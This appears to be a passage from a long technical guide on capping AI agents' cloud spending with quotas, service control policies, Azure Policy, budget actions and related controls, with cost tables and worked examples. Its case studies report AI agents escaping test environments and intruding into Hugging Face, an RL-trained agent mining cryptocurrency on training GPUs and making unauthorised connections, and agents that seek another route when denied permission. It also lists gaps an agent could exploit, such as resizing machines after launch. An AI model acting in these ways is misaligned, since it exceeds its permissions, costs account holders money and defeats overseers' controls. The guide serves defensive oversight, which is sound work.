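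The same case shows that Azure doesn't shut down existing machines when a quota is set below current use, so they keep adding charges. But it refused to let Shane move a 2-vCPU machine to another family, even though the move would have cut his use of the over-quota family from 4 vCPUs to 2. Stopping the machines didn't help, because stopped machines still count toward the quota. An account holder who gets a lower quota on Azure should delete surplus machines before it takes effect.

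### Moving quota out of an Azure subscription

Some Azure customers can lower a subscription's quota without asking Microsoft, by moving unused quota into a group. Microsoft's *Azure Quota Groups* describes these groups, which let several subscriptions share processor quota. The customer can later transfer quota from the group to any subscription in it. Azure still checks each new machine against the subscription's own quota, so an agent can't use quota that was moved out of its subscription.

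In an example in Microsoft's *Azure quota groups reference*, a subscription transfers 10 cores to its quota group and ends up with a limit of 50, so it must have started with 60. The API records the transfer as -10.

An agent's subscription would need a much larger transfer. According to Microsoft's *Quota operations guide*, a subscription under an Enterprise Agreement, Microsoft's contract for large customers, starts with 350 cores in each region and 350 in each machine family. To leave the agent 24 vCPUs in one family, the account holder would:

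1. Get the GroupQuota Request Operator role on a management group (a container for subscriptions) and the Quota Request Operator role on the agent's subscription.
2. Create a quota group there, which starts with a limit of 0, and add the agent's subscription to it. Joining doesn't change the subscription's quota.
3. Transfer 326 cores of the chosen family and region to the group.
4. Confirm that the subscription's limit for that family is now 24.

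Each transfer covers one family in one region. After one transfer, the other families and the regional total each still have a limit of 350 vCPUs, so the agent can run that many by choosing a machine from another family. The account holder has to repeat the transfer for each family and region or block the others with a policy.

Microsoft's documents conflict on how much quota a subscription can transfer to its group. One entry in *Az.Quota Module* limits the transfer to quota that came from the group, while another allows any unused quota. *Submit an Azure Quota Group limit increase request* supports the second reading. It explains a negative number as cores moved from the subscription to the group, and the number could never fall below zero if a subscription could only return what it had received. Microsoft doesn't state a minimum that the subscription must keep, other than the quota in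 use. The account holder can test the limit by transferring a few cores first.

Anyone with the right roles can move the cores back without Microsoft's approval, so the agent must not have those roles. To make the decrease harder to reverse, the account holder could also remove the agent's subscription from the group after transferring the 326 cores, then delete the group. A subscription keeps its lowered quota when it leaves the group, and deleting a group destroys any quota left in it. The subscription should therefore stay at 24 cores, and any increase would need a new request to Microsoft. Colleagues would lose the 326 cores too, so it is best to use a group created only for this purpose.

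A separate setting, which Microsoft calls group enforcement, makes the group's limit the overall quota for every subscription in it. Those subscriptions can no longer request quota individually. Several agents could then share one limit, much as they can in an Oracle compartment. However, the commands are in a preview module that Microsoft doesn't recommend for production, and turning enforcement off requires removing every subscription and deleting the group.

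Azure quota groups cover only compute quota for virtual machines, and pay-as-you-go customers can't use them. Microsoft's main guide lists only Enterprise Agreement and internal subscriptions as eligible, while its reference page also lists the Microsoft Customer Agreement.

### Workspace quotas in Azure Machine Learning

Azure Machine Learning, a service for training and running models, lets customers cap how much of a subscription's quota one team or agent can use. Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas and limits for resources with Azure Machine Learning* covers quotas for individual workspaces, where the work takes place. Several projects can share a kind of workspace called a hub. By default, all hubs draw on the subscription's quota for each machine family, but customers can set a maximum per family for each hub.

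Suppose a subscription has a quota of 100 vCPUs of a GPU family for machine learning, and the account holder limits the agent's hub to 12. The agent can't use more than 12 in that hub, and colleagues can use the rest. This caps the hub below the provider's value without requiring a separate subscription.

But the cap applies only to machines that Azure Machine Learning manages. Ordinary virtual machines have their own quota, so the cap doesn't limit an agent that can create them. A new hub also has access to the full 100 vCPUs until someone sets a maximum. An account holder who relies on this cap should deny the agent permission to create hubs or ordinary virtual machines, or to change the quotas.

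### Policies that allow only certain machines and regions

Most AWS customers must rely on substitutes for lower quotas, and the most useful is a service control policy set above the agent's account. AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud (Amazon EC2)* includes one that blocks launches of every machine type except the small t2.micro. AWS's *General examples* includes another that blocks requests outside two named regions.

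The following policy applies both ideas to an agent that needs only t3.medium machines, which have 2 vCPUs, in Ireland:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "OnlySmallMachines",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringNotEquals": { "ec2:InstanceType": "t3.medium" }
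      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "OnlyOneRegion",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "ec2:*",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringNotEquals": { "aws:RequestedRegion": "eu-west-1" }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NoWayAround",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "ec2:ModifyInstanceAttribute",
        "servicequotas:RequestServiceQuotaIncrease",
        "servicequotas:StartAutoManagement",
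        "servicequotas:UpdateAutoManagement",
        "support:CreateCase",
        "organizations:LeaveOrganization"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The last statement bans `ec2:ModifyInstanceAttribute` because the size rule checks only new launches. Without the ban, the agent could launch a t3.medium, stop it, change it to a 48-vCPU type and start it again. AWS warns of a similar gap for disks, where a policy can control the type of a new disk but not a later change of type. The ban also blocks harmless changes, such as turning on protection against accidental deletion, so some agents may need a narrower rule. The statement also stops the agent from requesting more quota, turning on automatic increases or taking the account out of the organisation.

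A service control policy is hard for an agent to remove. According to AWS's *SCP syntax*, it limits even a user with full administrator rights in the account. It also applies to the account's root user, which normally has unrestricted access. But these policies have no effect in the organisation's management account, so the agent must work in a member account. They also don't restrict service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act for a customer. Some services launch machines through these roles, so the account holder should test whether the agent could use such a service to get a larger machine.

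The region rule above covers only EC2. AWS's own example covers every service except a long list of those that work globally, such as the permissions system. AWS cautions that this list may be incomplete, so an administrator who copies the example could block something the agent needs. The example also exempts two administrator roles, and an agent that could use either of them would not be bound by the rule.

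On Azure, the equivalent is Azure Policy. Its built-in rules "Allowed locations" and "Allowed virtual machine size SKUs" each take a list and can block anything not on it. Azure checks changes to existing resources as well as new ones, so resizing a machine doesn't get around the size rule. That rule doesn't cover scale sets (groups of identical virtual machines), which need their own rule. An agent with the Contributor role can't change policy assignments, but one with the Owner role can.

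### Why a policy can't replace a quota

Like an ordinary permission, this kind of policy evaluates each request separately and doesn't count the machines the account already has. A policy that allows only 2-vCPU machines would still allow a hundred of them, or 200 vCPUs. At the earlier illustrative price of $0.05 per vCPU-hour, they would cost $10 an hour, or $480 over 48 hours.

The policy would have refused the five 48-vCPU machines in the DN42 case. But an agent that believed it needed 240 vCPUs could have launched 120 machines with 2 vCPUs each instead, unless the account's quota stopped it. With a quota of *Q* vCPUs and a policy that allows only machines with *v* vCPUs, the agent can run up to *Q* / *v* machines, rounded down.

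| Quota in the allowed region | 2-vCPU machines the agent can run | Cost over 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 vCPUs | 2 | $9.60 |
| 24 vCPUs | 12 | $57.60 |
| 200 vCPUs | 100 | $480 |
| 1,920 vCPUs | 960 | $4,608 |

A size rule therefore does little to limit the total bill from ordinary machines when the quota is high. It is more useful for blocking machine types with a high price per vCPU, such as those with GPUs. A region rule reduces the total more reliably, for the same reason that setting quotas to zero in unused regions does on Google Cloud.

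### Maximum sizes on scaling groups

On AWS, the account holder can cap the number of machines in an Auto Scaling group, which launches and removes identical machines to maintain a desired number. A group of 4-vCPU machines with a maximum of six can hold 24 vCPUs, the same as the cap in the earlier example. AWS may briefly exceed the maximum by 10 per cent or one machine, whichever is greater, when it rebalances a group across data centres, so this group could reach seven machines, or 28 vCPUs.

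An Auto Scaling group's maximum size applies only to machines in that group. It works as a cap if the agent can change the group's desired size but can't launch machines directly, create another group, raise the maximum or edit the template that sets the machine type. In IAM, the agent gets `autoscaling:SetDesiredCapacity` but not `ec2:RunInstances` or `autoscaling:UpdateAutoScalingGroup`.

This suits an agent that runs a fixed kind of service and only decides how many copies it needs. An agent that builds new systems has to create machines of its own, and the maximum won't limit those.

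Azure's version is weaker because the maximum applies only to automatic scaling. Someone with permission to edit the scale set can manually set a higher number of machines, which lasts until automatic scaling lowers it. The same permission may let an agent change the machine size.

### Reserved concurrency on Lambda functions

AWS Lambda runs small programs, called functions, on servers that AWS manages. Reserved concurrency limits how many copies of one function can run at the same time. It also sets that capacity aside, so other functions in the account can't use it. A value of 0 stops the function from running.

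Lambda charges for memory and running time, so limiting how many copies of a function can run at once limits cost well. Suppose a function uses 1 GB of memory at an illustrative price of $0.06 per gigabyte-hour. If a loop keeps the function running constantly, ten copies cost $0.60 an hour, or $28.80 over 48 hours. At 1,000 copies, a common account-wide limit, the same 48 hours would cost $2,880. Lambda also charges a small fee for each call.

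Reserved concurrency applies to one function at a time, so an agent that can create functions could create another without a reservation and use the account's remaining concurrency. It is therefore best for an agent that runs existing functions and can't create new ones or change any function's settings. It also doesn't limit what a function does while it runs, so ten copies that each launch virtual machines could still run up a large bill.

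### Budget actions that withdraw permissions

When spending passes a chosen threshold, AWS Budgets can send an alert and also run a budget action. The action can attach a policy that removes permissions from the agent, apply a service control policy to its account, or stop virtual machines the account holder has listed. It can run automatically or after a person approves it.

Unlike the other substitutes, a budget action responds to the total bill across all the services it covers, but it triggers only after the money is spent. AWS's billing data lags by a day, so an agent running 1,920 vCPUs could spend $2,304 before the action triggers. In the DN42 case, an action set on a $100 budget might not have triggered until most of the bill had accrued.

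Withdrawing permission to launch machines also leaves existing ones running. The action that stops machines needs a list of them in advance, so it won't stop any that an agent launches after the list is made. Someone has to find and delete those by hand.

Azure's budget alerts can respond to forecast as well as actual spending, according to msbrettorg's *Glossary & FAQ*, but they don't withdraw permissions. An alert can start a program that does, though the account holder has to write that program and prevent the agent from changing it.

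### A fresh account left at its starting quotas

When a provider won't lower a quota, the account holder can start with an account whose quota is already low. AWS doesn't publish the value it will give a particular new account, but this command shows the current quota for standard machines in one region:

```
aws service-quotas get-service-quota \
  --service-code ec2 \
  --quota-code L-1216C47A \
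  --region eu-west-1
```

If the current quota is 5 and the agent needs 24, the account holder can request an increase to exactly 24. The quota then works as a self-imposed cap, even though the account holder set it by raising the limit. The account holder should make the request before attaching the policy above, which blocks quota requests for everyone in the account.

AWS may still raise the quota as the agent uses more. An organisation can also have a quota request template, which submits requests for preset increases whenever the organisation adds an account. The account holder should check for a template before creating the agent's account, because AWS has no simple way to reverse an increase.

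Azure gives pay-as-you-go subscriptions a default quota of 20 vCPUs per region and Enterprise Agreement subscriptions 350. Over 48 hours in one region, an agent could run up a processor bill of at most $48 under the first quota and $840 under the second. A company with an Enterprise Agreement might therefore want to put a small agent in a separate pay-as-you-go subscription. An agent running three 4-vCPU machines there would have 8 vCPUs to spare, enough to replace two machines at a time.

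An Azure Policy rule that permits only one location keeps the agent from using another 20 cores in each of the other regions. The agent shouldn't have the Contributor role if the account holder can avoid it, because that role includes permission to request more quota. A custom role limited to the tasks the agent performs is safer.

A new account's quotas stay low only if nobody raises them for a temporary job. If the agent needs 200 vCPUs for a week, the account holder can leave the original account's quota unchanged, create a second account for the job, and close it when the job is done.

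### Comparing the substitutes

| Control | Does it count totals? | Does it act before spending? | Who can undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS service control policy | No | Yes | An administrator of the organisation |
| Azure Policy | No | Yes | Anyone who can change policy assignments, including an Owner |
| Auto Scaling maximum | Yes, in one group | Yes | Anyone who can edit the group |
| Lambda reserved concurrency | Yes, for one function | Yes | Anyone who can change the function's concurrency |
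| AWS budget action | Yes, in money | No | Anyone who can edit the budget or detach the policy it applied |
| Fresh account | Yes, in each region | Yes | Anyone who can request an increase, if the provider agrees; AWS may also raise it |
| Azure quota group transfer | Yes, for one family in one region | Yes | Anyone with the quota roles on the group and subscription |
| Azure Machine Learning hub quota | Yes, in one hub | Yes | Anyone who can change the hub's quota |

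On AWS, the closest match to a lowered quota is a new member account with a service control policy. The account's starting quota limits the number of vCPUs, while the policy blocks other regions and stops the agent from requesting a quota increase. If AWS later raises the quota, the policy still blocks those regions, and an Auto Scaling maximum can limit the number of instances for an agent that works within one Auto Scaling group. On Azure, a quota group transfer or a new pay-as-you-go subscription can provide the low quota, and Azure Policy can block the remaining regions and machine families.

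## When a low quota blocks work or fails to limit damage

A low quota that works as the account holder intended may still block machines the agent needs for its work, and an agent can do serious damage without reaching the quota.

### Upgrades that need old and new machines together

The headroom formula leaves room for machines that overlap during an update, but upgrades of managed services such as Kubernetes clusters are easy to forget. On GKE, Google's managed Kubernetes, an upgrade normally starts a new machine, waits until it is ready, moves the work off an old machine and then deletes the old one. Google Cloud says moving the work can take up to an hour. Both machines count against the project's quota during that time, so Google Cloud recommends checking that there is enough quota before an upgrade.

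Suppose an agent's GKE cluster has six machines with 4 vCPUs each in one zone, under a quota of 24 vCPUs. The cluster uses the whole quota, so GKE won't start upgrading a machine until something frees 4 vCPUs. The old machines keep working, so the stalled upgrade may be the only symptom.

On AKS, Azure's managed Kubernetes, the upgrade fails if the subscription lacks the extra quota, according to Microsoft. One customer's upgrade left the cluster in a failed state. In its reply, Microsoft gave low quota as a possible cause and agreed that the error message should appear before the cluster fails. The customer can't roll back a failed upgrade. According to Microsoft's *AKS upgrades frequently asked questions*, the customer must fix the cause and try again, which in this case means finding more quota.

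A cluster can need much more quota during an upgrade than in normal use. In an example from Microsoft, a cluster has five pools of four machines, and each pool may grow by 50 per cent during an upgrade, so the upgrade needs quota for ten more machines. If each machine has 4 vCPUs, the cluster uses 80 vCPUs normally and 120 during the upgrade.

An account holder who wants to keep the cap low can reduce the number of temporary machines used during an upgrade. Microsoft's *Capacity and cost planning for Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) upgrades* describes the default of one extra machine as suitable for small clusters. AKS can also upgrade machines in place, which Microsoft recommends when a customer can't get more quota, though this may disrupt the work running on them. Otherwise, a person can raise the cap before a planned upgrade and lower it afterwards.

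### Failover to a region capped at zero

Setting quotas to zero in unused regions removes most of an agent's possible spending, but it also prevents the agent from moving its work to those regions during an outage. If its only open region fails, every request for replacement resources in another region gets a quota error with a limit of 0.

*REL01-BP02 Manage service quotas across accounts and regions*, part of AWS's Well-Architected guidance, recommends checking that the quotas in a standby region are high enough for the full load. It notes that failover tests rarely run at peak load, so they can miss a difference in quotas between regions. For example, with a standby cap of 4 vCPUs, a test with one 4-vCPU machine would pass even though a real failover of three such machines would fail.

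The account holder can open one standby region at the same cap as the main one. For the agent with a cap of 24 vCPUs, this doubles the 48-hour exposure from $57.60 to $115.20 at the earlier illustrative price. A Google Cloud project with a quota on total vCPUs across all regions can avoid this increase. If that quota stays at 24, the agent can use either region but no more than 24 vCPUs in total.

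The total still has to cover machines in the failed region. According to AWS's *REL01-BP06 Ensure that a sufficient gap exists between the current quotas*, active machines that a customer can't reach continue to use quota. An agent with 12 unreachable vCPUs in one region and 12 replacement vCPUs in another would need a total of 24.

A person could instead raise the standby region's quota when an outage begins. That keeps exposure lower, but someone has to be available to request the increase, and AWS advises customers to expect a wait.

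### Traffic peaks and sold-out machines

Autoscaling systems add machines as traffic rises, so a quota based on an ordinary week's usage may block machines needed on the busiest day. AWS's *REL01-BP01 Aware of service quotas and constraints* gives the example of a scaling group that reaches its account's quota during a surge in traffic. The existing machines keep running, but each must handle more requests, so users may notice slow responses before anyone reads the quota error.

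The error can also appear when the agent has plenty of unused quota in another machine family. Flexera's *GKE instance scaling fails due to quota exceeded errors* shows a message for Google's M1 machines with "Limit: 0.0". An agent using 12 of its 24 vCPUs on E2 machines would see much the same message if it requested an M1 machine and the account holder had set the M1 quota to zero.

Tight caps also make hardware shortages harder to work around. Darko's *Navigating Capacity Challenges on AKS with Node Auto Provisioning* lists quota errors and sold-out machine types as obstacles Azure customers face when traffic spikes. When Azure runs out of a machine type, Microsoft suggests trying a different size, zone or region. An agent limited to one machine family in one region can switch only to another zone or to another size in the same family.

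The account holder can reduce this risk by giving the agent quota in a second machine family. On Azure, the regional quota can cap the two families' combined use. If each family has a quota of 24 vCPUs and the regional quota is also 24, the agent can switch between families but can't run more than 24 vCPUs at once. The second family should have a similar price, since the regional quota limits the number of vCPUs, not their cost.

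### Deployments left half-finished

A deployment usually consists of many requests, and the provider can approve some before it refuses the rest. Suppose an agent requests eight machines with 4 vCPUs each, one at a time, under a cap of 24 vCPUs. The first six start and the last two fail. At $0.05 per vCPU-hour, the account holder pays $1.20 an hour for the six machines, though the system may not work without the other two.

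Google Cloud notes that retries keep failing until enough quota becomes available. The agent should therefore add up the vCPUs in its plan and compare the total with the available quota before it creates the first machine.

An agent that hits its quota may request a higher one, as both Google Cloud's *Errors when creating VMs* and AWS's *How do I troubleshoot InstanceLimitExceeded errors* recommend. The other common remedy, deleting unused resources, could do more harm. An agent making room for new machines might delete one that looks idle but holds the only copy of some test results.

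The instruction to stop and report a quota error should also tell the agent to list what it has already created. Restricting the agent's permissions gives firmer protection, because an agent that can delete only the machines and disks it created for the current task can't respond to a quota error by deleting older work.

### Resources that use quota without doing any work

An agent can also run out of quota when few or none of its machines are running. Providers differ in what they count:

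| Quota | Does a stopped machine count? | Does an unused reservation count? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, On-Demand vCPUs | No | Yes, for a Capacity Reservation |
| Azure, vCPUs | Yes | Yes, for some reservations in a single subscription |
| Google Cloud, vCPUs | No | Yes |

An agent that stops its Azure machines overnight to save money can run out of quota, because stopped machines still count toward it. If the agent stops three 4-vCPU machines and creates three more the next morning, it uses 24 vCPUs of quota while only 12 are running. Under a cap of 24, the next request fails. Deleting the old machines frees the quota, but this only works if nobody needs the data on them.

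Azure reservations can also use quota before any machine starts. In an example from Microsoft, a subscription reserves 10 single-vCPU machines, and Azure keeps 10 vCPUs of quota available for them. Under a cap of 24 vCPUs, that would leave 14 for everything else.

AWS has a separate quota for Spot machines, which cost less but may stop at short notice. According to AWS's *Spot Instance quotas*, if an agent terminates a Spot machine without cancelling the request that created it, the request still counts toward the quota until AWS detects the termination and closes the request. This delay could affect an agent that replaces Spot machines quickly.

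Sometimes the quota page appears to be wrong. In *What to do when Quota page shows CPUs per VM family*, a Google customer, rholowczak, reported 14 CPUs in use with no machines running. One suggestion was to request a small decrease and then an increase, so that Google would recalculate the number. A person should do this, because an agent with permission to change the quota could also raise its own cap.

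### AWS's advice to leave spare quota

AWS's Well-Architected guidance seems to argue against tight caps in general. It tells customers to keep their quotas far enough above peak use that replacements can start during a failure, and it says it is a mistake to set quotas from current needs without considering failover. But AWS also describes quotas as guardrails against accidents, and guarding against accidents is the reason for capping an agent.

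The advice applies to more than production workloads, the systems that customers or employees depend on. AWS also tells customers to manage quotas in other environments so that they don't hinder testing and development, although a refusal during a software test may delay work by only an hour.

The conflict is small for a modest agent in one region. AWS gives 15 per cent as an example of a suitable buffer. For the agent with a peak of 12 vCPUs, that would be 1.8 vCPUs, less than half the size of one of its machines. Its cap of 24 is low compared with the provider's default but already leaves a gap of 12.

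For a larger cluster, a 15 per cent buffer may be too small. A single pool of twenty 4-vCPU machines uses 80 vCPUs, so the buffer would raise the cap to 92, enough for three extra machines. Microsoft's *Upgrade options for Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) clusters* recommends letting production pools grow by 33 per cent during an upgrade, or about seven extra machines in this case. The account holder would have to raise the cap or accept a slower upgrade with three extra machines at a time.

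The same buffer can also produce false alarms. AWS's Trusted Advisor tool warns customers at 80 and 90 per cent of a quota, so a normal peak of 80 vCPUs under a quota of 92, or 87 per cent, triggers the first warning. A warning that appears at every normal peak is easy to ignore, so the account holder should either leave a wider gap or set a separate alert closer to the cap.

The conflict is harder to resolve for standby regions, where AWS recommends quotas that can support a full workload, while an account holder who fears a runaway agent wants them at zero. The choice depends on whether an outage would do more harm than the extra exposure, so no fixed percentage settles it.

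### The Hugging Face intrusion

Many harmful actions need hardly any new resources. An agent can delete a database or copy customer records from a machine that is already running. Even BigQuery's daily limit gives only weak protection against theft. With a cap of 1 TiB a day, an agent could still read a 5 GB customer list about 200 times.

The intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, shows that the amount of computing an agent uses can have little effect on the damage it does. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described how an autonomous AI agent system gained access to some internal datasets and to credentials for the company's services. Hugging Face didn't yet know which model the agents used, but five days later OpenAI (2026) connected the incident to an evaluation of its own models. OpenAI later acknowledged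 in a technical report that it had missed earlier signs of its models breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

A lower cloud quota at Hugging Face probably wouldn't have prevented the harm, because the agents gained access to systems that were already running. The only resource they used in large numbers was sandboxes (isolated environments for running programs). A limit on those might have slowed the intrusion, but each sandbox lasted only a short time, and an allocation quota limits only how many exist at once. With a cap of six sandboxes that last ten minutes each, an agent could still use 1,728 in 48 hours.

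The agents' activity didn't require much computing at Hugging Face's end either. The company recorded more than 17,000 events, which would average about six a minute over a 48-hour weekend. One small machine could handle that rate.

Narrower access would have done more to limit the damage. An agent's credentials should give access only to the data its task needs, and network rules should block connections to systems outside it. Quick detection also matters, and Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

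### Cryptomining with stolen AWS credentials

Cryptomining is different because the intruder's profit depends on how many processors they can use. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign detected on 2 November 2025, which The Hacker News (2025) reported in December. The intruders had valid credentials with broad permissions in several customers' accounts. They checked each account's quotas to see how many machines they could launch, and they started mining within ten minutes of first gaining access.

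Quotas largely determined the size of the operation. The intruders configured groups of machines to grow to as many as 999 each, then launched more machines directly to use up the remaining quota. They used both ordinary and Spot machines because the two have separate quotas.

Lower quotas would therefore have reduced the damage considerably. At the earlier illustrative price, miners could run up $96 in charges in the first hour in an account with 1,920 vCPUs, but only $1.20 with a cap of 24. The cap would also have limited charges before anyone read an alert, which is useful when mining starts in ten minutes. It wouldn't have kept the intruders out, and with broad permissions they might have asked AWS to raise it unless a policy above the account blocked the request.

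An account holder needs to cap or block Spot machines and Fargate separately, because a cap on ordinary virtual machines covers neither. Some of the intruders' groups of machines used Spot machines with GPUs, so a zero quota for ordinary GPU machines wouldn't have stopped them. The intruders also mined on Fargate, an AWS service that runs containers without the customer having to manage the underlying machines. In one request that AWS described, they asked for ten copies of a program with 16 vCPUs each, or 160 vCPUs.

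AWS doesn't include lower quotas in its recommendations. It advises temporary credentials, stronger sign-in checks, narrower permissions and better monitoring, all of which make a break-in less likely or easier to notice. These measures would also help against the phishing emails that AWS believes the intruders planned to send from the accounts. Sending those emails wouldn't have needed any of the machines the intruders used for mining.

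### GPUs that the agent already has

A quota also doesn't stop an agent from using its permitted machines for something other than its assigned task. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how developers trained Alibaba's ROME model to carry out tasks with software tools. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training favours those that earn a reward. In some runs, the agent used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, though neither its instructions nor its tasks called for this. It also made unauthorised network connections.

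The developers learned of the problem from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which flagged unusual traffic from the training servers. At first they suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. They then compared the alert times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with the agent's own actions.

A lower quota wouldn't have prevented the mining, because Alibaba had already provided the GPUs. Cutting the quota below what training needed would have slowed the training too. A cap could have kept the agent from adding more GPUs, but the paper describes only the misuse of existing ones. Its account gives no figure for how much computing the agent diverted, so the cost is unclear.

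Network restrictions fit this case better. Mining software normally must communicate with other computers, so blocking outside connections that the task doesn't need would make mining much less useful. The account holder can also compare the agent's processor or GPU use with its finished work. If the machines are busy all night and no job has moved forward, someone should investigate.

### Costs that a quota doesn't count

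Some requests create large charges without using any quota. On Google Cloud, a customer can get a discount through a spend-based commitment, a contract to spend at least a certain amount on a service. According to Google Cloud, these commitments require no quota. A commitment of $10 an hour for one year would cost $87,600, no matter how low the agent's processor quota is. The agent shouldn't have permission to buy commitments.

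A processor cap doesn't limit the cost of network traffic either. A machine that sends one gigabit per second transfers 450 GB an hour. At an illustrative $0.10 per gigabyte, that costs $45 an hour, or $2,160 over 48 hours, compared with $57.60 for all 24 of the agent's vCPUs. An agent that copies a large dataset to the wrong place could incur this cost with a single machine.

A quota may also be set to "Unlimited" by default, as BigQuery's per-user limit is, so the account holder should look for that value in the quota list of every service the agent can use.

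A single resource can have several quotas, so it's easy to miss one. Google Cloud lists five for the L4 GPU: standard, committed, virtual workstation, preemptible and preemptible virtual workstation. Setting the standard quota to zero could leave preemptible L4s available if the project has a separate quota for them.

### Small excesses that run for months

A low cap limits the hourly cost, but a forgotten machine can run for thousands of hours. One spare 4-vCPU machine at $0.05 per vCPU-hour costs $0.20 an hour, or $1,752 a year. If an agent ran all 24 vCPUs its cap allows and nobody noticed, the processor bill would reach the original $6,531.30 charge in the DN42 case after about 227 days.

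Lowering the cap further doesn't solve the problem of forgotten machines, because one may fit within the spare quota the agent needs for updates. The account holder may notice it only when an update fails for lack of quota. The account holder can instead require an expiry date on everything the agent creates and have a separate program list or delete anything past its date.

Budget alerts are more useful here than against a sudden runaway, because a day's delay matters when an agent is spending $96 an hour but not when one machine is wasting $4.80 a day. The alert threshold has to be close to normal spending, though. If the agent usually costs $450 a month, a forgotten machine raises the bill to about $596, which would not trigger an alert set at $1,000.

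## Which agent-operated accounts tight quotas suit

A tight quota suits some agent-operated accounts and harms others. An account holder can usually tell which by asking four questions:

- Does the feared harm grow with quantity?
- Is legitimate demand predictable?
- How costly is a refusal?
- How quickly can a person raise the cap?

A cap can only reduce harm that grows with quantity, such as the cost of unwanted machines. An account holder who mainly fears deletion or theft should tighten permissions first.

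The account holder can judge how steady demand is by comparing the peaks of several past weeks. If the peaks were 12, 12, 16 and 12 vCPUs, a cap of 24 will rarely block legitimate work. If they were 12, 60, 8 and 140, a cap that suits most weeks will block legitimate work in the others.

A refusal takes at least some staff time, and the agent may also look for a way around it. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Amazon security executive Eric Brandwine described agents that fix on one destructive step and, when denied permission, search for another path to the same goal. He said that explaining why permission was denied gave "dramatically better results", though he offered no figures. A quota error doesn't include that explanation, so the agent's instructions should explain that the cap is deliberate and that going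 around it could cost the company money.

How long it takes to raise a cap depends on the provider and the staff. Google Cloud may not grant an increase in full, so it is better to have a high value approved first and then set the cap below it. Someone with the right role must also be available to raise the cap. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* warns that agents can stall indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable. An account holder can measure the delay by asking a colleague to raise the cap one weekend and timing it.

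### Weighing the savings against the refusals

The figures in this comparison are invented. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance each month of running out of control, and that a runaway would cost $2,400 under the default quotas. That is the earlier worst case of 100 vCPUs in each of ten regions for 48 hours. The value of a cap is then:

**Expected monthly saving = chance of a runaway × (exposure without the cap − exposure with the cap)**

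A cap of 24 vCPUs in one region lowers the exposure to $57.60, which saves 0.02 × $2,342.40, or about $47 a month. If the cap causes three refusals a month and each costs $20 in staff time, the refusals cost $60 and the account holder loses $13 a month. A cap of 32 vCPUs saves about $46 a month. If it causes only one refusal a month, the account holder gains $26.

| Cap | Exposure over 48 hours | Expected saving per month | Cost of refusals per month | Net result per month |
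|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 vCPUs in one region | $57.60 | $46.85 | $60 (three) | −$13.15 |
| 32 vCPUs in one region | $76.80 | $46.46 | $20 (one) | $26.46 |
| 100 vCPUs in one region | $240 | $43.20 | $0 (none) | $43.20 |

The eight extra vCPUs add less than 40 cents a month to the expected loss, so they are worth having if they prevent a single refusal that costs $20 in four years. The loosest cap does best because nearly all the saving comes from closing the other nine regions. For ordinary processors at these prices, an account holder needs a particular reason to set a much lower cap, such as refusals that cost almost nothing.

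The result depends heavily on the 2 per cent figure. At 3 per cent, the 24-vCPU cap would save about $70 a month and cover the cost of its three refusals. The calculation overstates the savings by assuming that every runaway reaches the full exposure, and it leaves out the time spent setting the cap. If setup takes an hour of staff time at $80, the 32-vCPU cap needs about three months to recover that cost.

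An average also doesn't distinguish a rare large loss from a steady small one. A freelancer who couldn't pay a $2,400 bill might reasonably accept losing $13 a month to refused requests as a kind of insurance.

### Recommendations for four accounts

The tests lead to a different conclusion for each of the four accounts below. In all four, harm from excess machines grows with the number of machines, so the conclusions depend on the other tests.

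| Account | Is demand predictable? | Cost of a refusal | Can a person raise the cap in time? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's test sandbox | Yes | A delayed test | Usually | Tight cap |
| Agent that creates an environment for each code change | Within a range | A colleague waits | In working hours | Cap with headroom |
| Research agent that needs GPUs in bursts | Only job by job | A delayed experiment | Yes, before each job | Temporary cap raised per job |
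| Operations agent that scales a live service | No | Lost sales or an outage | Often not | No cap below the default |

A tight cap suits a coding agent's sandbox best. Nobody outside the team depends on the sandbox, so the agent can delete old machines before it starts new ones, and the cap needs no room for both. With a peak of 12 vCPUs and one spare 4-vCPU machine, the cap would be 16. The cap also serves as an alarm, because a runaway agent reaches 16 vCPUs sooner than 100, and the refusal gives the developer a reason to look. If the developer stops the agent after two hours instead of 48, the largest processor bill falls from $38.40 to $1.60. The account holder should keep customer data out of the sandbox, since the cap won't protect that data.

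Some agents build a temporary copy of an application for each proposed code change so that reviewers can try it. Demand varies with the number of open changes. Suppose each copy uses 4 vCPUs and a team usually has six copies, but ten in the week before a release. A cap of 24 vCPUs would block four colleagues in the busy week, at a cost of $80. A cap of 48 allows all ten copies and two more, and at the same 2 per cent chance of a runaway it adds only $1.15 a month to the expected loss. However, the higher cap would not stop six forgotten copies from running in an ordinary week, so each copy also needs an expiry date.

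For the research agent, a standing cap high enough for the largest job leaves expensive GPUs available all week. Suppose the agent needs eight GPUs for six hours each week, at an illustrative $5 per GPU-hour. With a standing cap of eight, a runaway could cost $1,920 over 48 hours. If a person raises the quota from zero for each job, and a script deletes the machines and resets the quota to zero after six hours, the agent can spend at most $240 per job. If the chance of a runaway is 2 per cent a month, the temporary cap saves an expected $33.60 a month, which is more than the $20 of staff time needed for four increases at $5 each. For GPUs at $1.40 an hour, it would save only about $9 a month, and a standing cap would be the better choice.

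The script must delete the machines as well as lower the quota, because lowering the quota alone would probably leave them running. The provider should also have approved eight GPUs in advance, and the agent must not have the script's credentials.

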